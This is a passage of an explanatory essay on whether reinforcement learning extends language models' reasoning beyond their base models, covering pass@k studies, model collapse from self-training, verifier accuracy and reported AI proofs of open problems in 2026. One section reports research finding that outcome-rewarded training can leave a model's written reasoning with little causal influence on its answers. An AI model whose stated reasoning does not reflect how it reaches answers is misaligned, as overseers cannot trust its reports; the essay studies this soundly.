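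The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested programming models and one that answers questions about pictures, but these had already learned to follow instructions before reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

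They also followed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 through a training run on olympiad problems.

| Training steps | 1 attempt, practised problems | 256 attempts, practised problems | 1 attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

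Between steps 150 and 450, the model's score on a single attempt rose by 16 points for problems it had practised but only 3 points for new ones. Over the whole run, the share of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by 5 points.

The trained models also solved fewer distinct problems in two comparisons. The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, one of which the starting model never solved.

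Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models, but some of their results support this less clearly. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning methods and tested each version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% compared with 96.2%. They also used only two AIME problems to support their claim that the base model already assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions.

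### Why training can miss what the base model can do

Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is about 1.6% for a training group of 16 and about 23% for a test with 256 attempts. The training group will therefore usually contain only failures, which gives every answer an advantage of zero, while the test has a fair chance of counting the problem as solved.

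| Success rate per attempt | Success in a group of 16 | Success in 256 attempts | Success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Yue and colleagues used groups of 8 in most of their training runs, which reduces the 1.6% to 0.8%. Raising the group size to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results with many attempts, but the base model still overtook it.

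According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), if a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. This is highest when p is one half. Self-play between equals automatically keeps p near one half, but a fixed list of problems does not, so some problems remain too hard for the model to learn from.

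Zero advantages explain why a model fails to learn the hardest problems, but not why it can no longer solve some that it could solve before. Suppose, for example, that 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 40% only with a diagram, and that the model cannot tell which are which. The base model tries algebra 90% of the time, so it solves 58% of problems on one attempt and practically all of them in 256. Training rewards algebra more often, so the model learns to use only algebra. Its score on one attempt rises to 60%, but it can no longer solve the diagram problems in any number of attempts.

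Models trained with reinforcement learning give less varied answers than their base models. Yue and colleagues tested how much this contributes to the performance gap between them by raising a trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This closed only part of the gap, so the loss of variety doesn't fully explain it.

They also suggest that language models differ from game-playing programs because of pretraining. An answer far from what a language model learned in pretraining is usually nonsense and receives no reward. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but it also keeps the model close to solutions it was already likely to produce.

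### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time. By the arithmetic above, it would "solve" 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. A language model can guess better than that, because it can rule out many answers without solving the problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses explain much of Yue and colleagues' result. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model trained by reinforcement learning outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

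They also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that the model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about 1.46 and the others about −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning without checking it. This works only if correct reasoning produces correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The signal is weak when answers are easy to guess, as in many multiple-choice tests.

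An example from Yue and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a real solution. They print the 7-billion-parameter base model's answer to an AIME problem about the belongings of a town's 900 residents, and label it correct. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Its final method is sound, so the answer is not a blind guess, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

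Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading every solution that led to a correct answer on the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, leaving out one unclear case, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that lucky guesses helped the base model more than the trained one.

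Guessing also doesn't easily explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues cite other research in which a trained model kept its lead on programming problems even after many attempts, so the evidence there is mixed too. Their own result depends on the model that graded the reasoning. They checked some of its grades by hand, but over 1,024 attempts even occasional errors could change which problems count as solved.

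Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its reasoning off at different points to see whether the answer changed, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning alone was enough to work out the answer. After training, the written reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and was less sufficient in 17. In tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

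Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. This result comes from a small model on artificial puzzles, many of which it could apparently learn to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Wen and colleagues' argument may still hold for competition mathematics, where it is much harder to reach the answer without those steps.

### Longer training and new combinations of skills

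In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, compared with 450 in Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table. The 136,000 problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model exploring, the researchers penalized it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy.

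On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But on some mathematics tests, pass@k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model was also not a base model. It had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and some of what longer training brought out may have come from those solutions.

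Other researchers use artificial tasks so that they know exactly what a model could do before reinforcement learning. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues, used invented functions that change strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a word and another double each letter, so applying both in turn to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The researchers taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including longer chains of functions. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps.

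A model can start solving longer problems just by becoming more reliable at each step. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right half the time. It completes a ten-step solution in about 0.1% of attempts and a twenty-step solution in about one attempt in a million, so even 256 attempts at the longer problem would almost certainly fail. If practice on the shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90% without teaching it any new steps, it completes ten steps 35% of the time and twenty steps 12% of the time. In cases like this, whether the model has gained a new ability or is using old ones better is largely a matter of definition.

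Practice still has to start with problems the model sometimes solves. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue also used artificial problems built from known basic operations. They found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but within reach. This fits the arithmetic of zero advantages, and it suggests that studies can reach opposite conclusions because their problems differ in difficulty.

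### Adding a teacher

Yue and colleagues found that imitation clearly did extend the range of problems a base model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that imitation can introduce solutions that a small model would be unlikely to find through trial and error. It does not show that a model can exceed its demonstrators, because the teacher was much stronger than the model it taught.

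Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated a three-stage process three times:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs for a first success.
2. A stronger model writes detailed solutions to a few problems that the model solves only after many attempts or not at all. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
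3. The model practises by reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty. The selection leans towards hard problems but includes enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

The test problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

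The results behind the average of −0.5 vary widely. Ordinary training raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME by 24.4 points and lowered Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18.2 points. It also did better than the new method in two of the 15 comparisons. So even within one study, reinforcement learning can increase or reduce the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the model and the test.

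Some of the gains over the starting models may also come from adapting to the test conditions instead of learning to solve harder problems. One of the five starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt in this study and only 5 of the 30 in 256 attempts. DeepSeek had reported that it scored 86% on the same competition, and Wen and colleagues used it to judge reasoning. Something in the test, such as a tight limit on answer length, probably lowered its score.

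The method also returns to using demonstrations. Each model imitated only 60 to 103 solutions over the three rounds, but these covered exactly the problems on which reinforcement learning gave little or no signal. Cai and colleagues did not test the other parts of the method without the teacher, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from better-chosen problems or repeated rounds of practice. The result is evidence that a little imitation can help reinforcement learning exceed a base model's limit, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

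### The base model's limit and the demonstrators' limit

This dispute compares trained models with their base models, while the claim that imitation sets a ceiling compares trained models with people. A model could stay within its base model's range and still exceed every person. Suppose that a base model produces a correct proof of an open problem once in 1,000 attempts. In that case, 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including a correct proof, which a proof checker could identify, and reinforcement learning could then make the model produce it regularly. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the base model already had this ability, although no human demonstrator had known the proof.

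The results from the chess models and the two-step questions show that a model can exceed its demonstrators through imitation alone. Yue and colleagues' finding would support a human-level ceiling only if base models could never produce anything better than people do, even rarely, and the study did not test that. An imitator is unlikely to play a one-in-10,000 move like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol, but a system that makes many attempts and has a good way to judge them could readily find one.

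A model can also outperform its base model without exceeding people. The competition problems in these studies all have answers that people already know, and marking the model's attempts requires those answers. Solving more of these problems therefore cannot meet Cunningham's super-strong standard, however much the model improves on its base model.

The limit at large k also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they chose practical numbers of attempts. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2% per attempt.

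For most users, the score on one attempt matters more, because someone who can't check the answers gains little from one correct solution among 255 wrong ones. On Yue and colleagues' new olympiad problems, reinforcement learning nearly tripled the chance that a single answer was right. The base model's wider range can be more valuable where a reliable verifier is available, as with formal proofs, because a program can discard the failures.

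### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures for a single model. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining the base model took 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Reinforcement learning therefore used just under 4% of the total for the two stages.

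The share has grown since then. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as on the same scale as pretraining. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that its budget for training after pretraining exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. There seems to be no published breakdown for the leading models of 2026 that would confirm or refute Sutskever's claim that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining.

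Pretraining and reinforcement learning compare very differently when measured by feedback rather than by computation. Pretraining provides a target for every token, while a checked answer provides only one result, right or wrong, for thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on about 2.8 million tokens for every answer later checked during reinforcement learning.

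## Training models on their own output: collapse and improvement

DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved by learning from its own answers, with a program checking each one. Without the check, repeatedly training a model on its own output (synthetic data) usually makes it worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. Repeated imitation leads to collapse when no new information enters the process, but a fairly small amount of outside information can lead to improvement instead.

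### How a copy of a copy loses rare cases

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a neural network. We draw 100 numbers from the curve, calculate their mean and variance (a measure of how spread out they are), and use these to define a new bell curve. Then we draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat.

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance tends to be too small. For n numbers, it averages 1 − 1/n times the true variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recover this familiar result as a special case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 500 rounds keep less than 1%. After 100 rounds, the centre of the curve has also typically moved about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.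 If many people ran the experiment separately, they would end up with narrow curves in different places.

Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that every chain still collapses, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If a quantity is equally likely to rise by half or fall by half, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it. A few chains with very large variances keep the average up while the variance of most chains shrinks.

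Words disappear in a similar way. Suppose each new collection of text is the same size as the last one and is sampled at random from its word frequencies. A word that appeared once in the original has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The chance is 18% for a word that appeared ten times and less than one in a million for a word that appeared 100 times.

If the sampling continues long enough, only one option survives, and each option's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. In the earlier example of Canberra and Sydney, a long chain of exact imitators ends up always answering Canberra in 60% of cases and always answering Sydney in the other 40%.

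### Language models that learn from their own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles. The next generation trained on these continuations, generated its own, and so on.

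Later generations were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a confused paragraph about church architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Generated text became more predictable overall, but it also included a growing number of passages that the first model would almost never have written. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

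When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. But these models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original articles may not be the only reason. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes rare wording faster than random sampling would.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody throws away the old internet when new text appears. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything already collected. In a simple linear model, let c be the error of the first generation. With replacement, the error after n generations is cn. With accumulation, it is

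c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65c. After 100 generations the errors are 100c and 1.63c. Accumulation works because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, which reduces its contribution to the squared error by a factor of n².

They found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on short children's stories. Test error rose when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. Models still got worse when each replacement dataset was larger than the last, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the protection came from keeping those stories in the training data and did not require human authors. Accumulating data protected one type of image model less, and its error still rose slowly as its generated faces lost details such as glasses.

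Developers often cannot tell which new text is synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer prove that a bell curve fitted to a growing, unsorted mixture of real and synthetic data still converges on the true distribution if any fixed share of each new batch is real. Even if every addition is synthetic, starting with 100 real numbers preserves at least 98% of the variance on average, compared with 37% after 100 rounds in which each new synthetic set replaces the previous data. But even with some real data in each batch, convergence can be extremely slow. Halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data if all new data are real, but about 32 times as much if only a tenth are.

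Collapse is avoidable, but accumulation mainly prevents losses. In the linear model, no later generation does better than the first. A loop needs something besides accumulation to surpass its original demonstrators.

### A drift towards the learner's own assumptions

Researchers in cultural evolution had studied the same loop under the name iterated learning, in which each person learns a behaviour from someone who learned it in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads. Each of their learners starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible language before hearing anything. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with what it hears, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and speaks it to the next learner.

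Suppose that there are two languages, A and B, and that every learner's prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner hears one utterance, which fits the speaker's language 90% of the time and the other language 10% of the time. After an utterance that fits A, the learner's probability for A is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 93%.

After an utterance that fits B, the probability of A is 14%. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner picks A with probability 0.1 × 93% + 0.9 × 14%, or about 22%. The probability rises to 36% for the second learner, 54% for the fifth and 59% for the tenth. It settles at 60%, exactly the prior, whether the first speaker used A or B.

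In the general proof, Bayes' rule shows that if one learner's language is a random draw from the prior, the next learner's is too. The chain therefore stays at the prior once it gets there, and it will get there as long as every language can eventually lead to every other. The first speaker's influence fades because their data enter only once, while the prior influences every learner. Clearer data slow the drift but don't change the final distribution.

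The outcome is different if learners always pick the most probable language, as a model does at a temperature near zero. In the example, they would follow the utterance they heard, and each language would end up with half the speakers. But a strong bias can take over completely. If the prior for A were 95%, one utterance would never outweigh it, and everyone would speak A from the first learner on. In an experiment by Kalish (2007), people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains drifted towards rising straight lines, whatever relationship they had started with.

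In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues extend the theory to language models that learn from their own output. They prove that, if a model behaves like a Bayesian learner who picks the most probable hypothesis, the chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours. With a filter that rules out bad hypotheses, the chain settles on one that the prior favours among those left. They point out that even a perfect filter has a drawback, because the chain loses a good hypothesis if the prior slightly favours another good one.

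*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the fullest test on ordinary language. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. In Llama 2, rare sentence patterns kept 32% of their variety, while common ones kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other patterns that depend on context disappeared early. Irregular verbs also became regular, starting with rare ones. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

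Guo and colleagues found that one ability improved before it declined. On a test of combining familiar words and structures in new ways, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% in three generations, then fell to 21% by the tenth. They attribute the rise to a preference for simple, regular patterns, which at first makes language more systematic but later removes distinctions. A related measure also rose slightly when they started from artificial text that was already perfectly regular, so removing noise does not fully explain the improvement.

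How a network learns also affects which patterns survive repeated training on model output. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks simple enough to describe with exact equations. A network with a single layer learns all patterns at once and, if training stops early, loses part of each. If every generation learns 95% of a pattern, only 36% is left after 20 generations. Networks with more layers can learn strong patterns almost fully before they begin on weak ones, so a chain of them can keep the reusable parts of a language and drop the irregular ones.

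Text can drift when a model repeatedly processes its own output, even without retraining. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on. When one model always chose the most probable wording, it alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

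### Keeping only the answers that pass

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method that trains a model on its own reasoning but discards most of the mistakes. It has four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of many problems with known answers.
2. A program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, it sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
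4. The researchers train the original model on all the solutions they have kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone. ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, leaves out the hints in step 3 and samples many solutions to each problem. Training with it worked better than training on human-written solutions.

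Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems ten times each.

| Problems | Number | Success rate per attempt | Correct solutions kept | Problems with at least one kept solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 50% | 2,000 | almost 400 |
| Hard | 400 | 5% | 200 | about 160 |
| Out of reach | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Only 22% of the model's solutions are correct, but it trains only on those. If training raises its success rate on the hard problems from 5% to 15%, the next round will produce a correct solution to about 320 of them instead of 160. The easy problems supply 91% of the kept solutions, so the model mostly trains on what it can already do. Keeping at most one solution per problem would raise the hard problems' share from 9% to 29%. ReST-EM also limits the number of solutions per problem, but less strictly.

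Each round is ordinary imitation learning, with the model's earlier self as the demonstrator. The model improves because the program keeps only the solutions that pass. If it kept 2,200 solutions at random, about 22% of them would be correct, and a perfect imitator's pass rate would stay the same. The program adds only a yes or no for each attempt. With a pass rate of 22%, each result carries at most 0.76 bits of information, so all 10,000 results carry less than a kilobyte. The rest of the information in the training data came from the model, which could already produce correct solutions but couldn't reliably identify them.

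In STaR, that kilobyte comes from an answer key. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the key can only confirm answers that someone has already found. A proof checker or test suite can also confirm new answers, because it checks the solution itself.

### How accurate the check must be

Most checks make mistakes. Suppose a verifier judges right and wrong answers equally well. If a share a of the model's answers are right and the verifier's accuracy is v, the share of kept answers that are right is

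av / (av + (1 − a)(1 − v)).

| Verifier's accuracy | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 20% of the time | Model right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 60% | 69% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Any verifier that is right more than half the time improves the data, but right answers will outnumber wrong ones only if its accuracy exceeds 1 − a, where a is the share of the model's answers that are right. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found a similar sharp threshold in a simplified classification problem with unlimited data. With a perfect verifier, training on the selected synthetic data worked as well as training on clean data. The last column matters most for the ceiling claim because a model trying something beyond its demonstrators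 will usually fail. If only 1% of its answers are right, a verifier with 90% accuracy lets through about 11 wrong answers for every right one.

Whether a verifier's mistakes are random or consistent matters as much as how many it makes. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and a verifier with 80% accuracy errs at random. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly in each round, its accuracy rises to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. If the verifier instead accepts every right answer and always the same quarter of the wrong ones, accuracy still rises to 50% in the first round but then stops improving, because the verifier accepts all the wrong answers that remain.

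*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies biased verifiers in a linear model. Filtering can improve the model in the short term, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's estimate. The early gains therefore level off or reverse unless the verifier is reliable. This closely resembles Griffiths and Kalish's result, with the verifier's estimate in place of the learners' prior.

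### When judging is easier than generating

A model can sometimes act as its own verifier, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Cunningham's tacit knowledge, the ability to recognise a good picture without being able to paint one, is another example.

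Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had models score their own answers and calculated how much accuracy rose when only the higher-scored answers counted. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the ones it scores highly are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. With some scoring methods, the gap grew with pretraining compute. There was almost no gap on factual questions, because checking an answer about who won an award requires the same information as producing it.

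Training closes the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them, because a model that routinely produces answers it would approve has little left to reject. Song and colleagues found that improvement stopped after two or three rounds and that the models' solutions became less varied. The loop takes in no outside information, so it can make a model better at using what it knows but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes both when answering and when judging.

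### Where the gains have stopped

The best-documented self-training loops with outside checks have improved models further. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Xinyu Guan and colleagues at Microsoft ran four rounds of self-training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much larger model, wrote the first set of solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from those and then from its own. Programs checked individual steps as well as final answers. On a standard set of competition problems, the small model's single-attempt score rose from 58.8% to 69.6%, 73.6%, 75.8% and finally 78.4%. The larger model scored 75.3%, so the student overtook its demonstrator.

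By then the system had solved about 90% of its practice problems. The researchers looked at 20 of the unsolved ones and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them. They stopped there because errors in the key left the system little to learn from the remaining problems.

A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, but the supply of suitable problems can still run out. *STP* (2025), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, addresses this by training a model to write mathematical statements as well as prove them. A model that retrains only on its own successful proofs soon finds few new ones, because most of the remaining statements are too hard. Dong and Ma's model proposed new statements that it could only just prove and practised on those. The best earlier method had proved 13% of a large collection of statements, and their model proved about twice as many.

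On some tasks, a model can improve by training on its own output even if the answers are only weakly checked. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee and colleagues started with models that could add numbers of up to ten digits. The models answered slightly longer problems, trained on those answers, and repeated the process with longer problems. They reached 100 digits with no sign of levelling off. A model that is reliable at ten digits is usually right at eleven, so crude filters, such as dropping answers that are too short, can be enough. These models went far beyond the problems in their demonstrations, although they were extending a procedure they already had.

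General writing has no such scale of difficulty. Guo and colleagues repeated their ten generations with a larger model selecting the best 70% of passages. It judged them by whether a reader could answer questions about them, summarize them and find them consistent. Accuracy on the test of new combinations rose from 34% to 44% by the fifth generation and was still 41% at the tenth. On their main measure of systematic language, keeping a random 70% did no better than keeping everything. The filter prevented collapse, but most of the gain came early, and the larger model was a source of new information.

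### Selection among people and selection among samples

Self-training with a filter closely resembles Henrich's model of copying among people. Most of a model's attempts at a hard problem fail, and the next version learns from the ones that succeed.

Training a model on its own correct solutions can make it stop using methods it still needs, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on a kind of problem, and method A works in 50% of attempts and method B in 25%. A perfect verifier keeps twice as many solutions that use A, so the next version uses A twice as often as B. The ratio reaches 32 to 1 after five rounds and over 1,000 to 1 after ten. The model may then fail on problems that only B can solve, as in the earlier example of algebra and diagrams.

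People can lose alternatives in this way too, but more slowly. In the tournaments, populations kept their knowledge of behaviours that hardly anyone used. People also learn from different teachers, work on different problems and see different parts of the world, so their mistakes and good ideas vary. A thousand samples from one network share the same training and many of the same blind spots. In Henrich's formula, their number, N, is large, but their variation, β, can be small, and each round of selection tends to reduce it. Irregular verb forms in Guo and colleagues' experiment declined by 15% even with the quality filter, compared with 43% without it.

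Developers can slow the loss by limiting how many solutions they keep for each problem, mixing in the original data, or stopping early. They can also do something that isn't possible with a human population, which is to sample from a saved earlier version of the model to get methods that later versions have stopped using.

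## New proofs and new methods in 2026

Researchers tested nearly all the models discussed so far on problems that somebody could already solve. Silver and Sutton had in mind the harder test of discovering something that nobody has discovered. In 2023, language models seemed weak even at small inventions. By December 2026, they had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### New uses for familiar objects

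Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, compared children and language models on tasks that require invention. In their main test, whose results appear in the published version of the paper, the children and models had to choose a substitute tool, such as something to draw a circle with when there is no compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot with a round base, which would work; and a stove, which would not. For comparison, the researchers also asked which objects go together.

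| | Matches related objects | Chooses the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| Four other language models | 60–75% | 9–59% |

GPT-4 was almost as good as people at matching related objects but further behind at choosing an unusual tool. In related experiments, children worked out which objects switched on a machine by trying different combinations. Language models given written descriptions of such trials mostly failed to find the rule.

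Scores on the tool problems were already changing fast. An OpenAI model a few months older than GPT-4 scored 9%, so the gap between GPT-4 and the children is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The test also cannot show whether a model meets Cunningham's super-strong standard, because the researchers already knew the answers and most adults found them.

### Hundreds of open problems

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution for a model to imitate. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the first historically significant proof by an AI model came on 20 May 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

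On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by finding one exception. Most of the others prove or disprove something about every case.

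In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that calculating the permanent takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

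In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which are topologically equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. A computer-checked proof confirms the main result.

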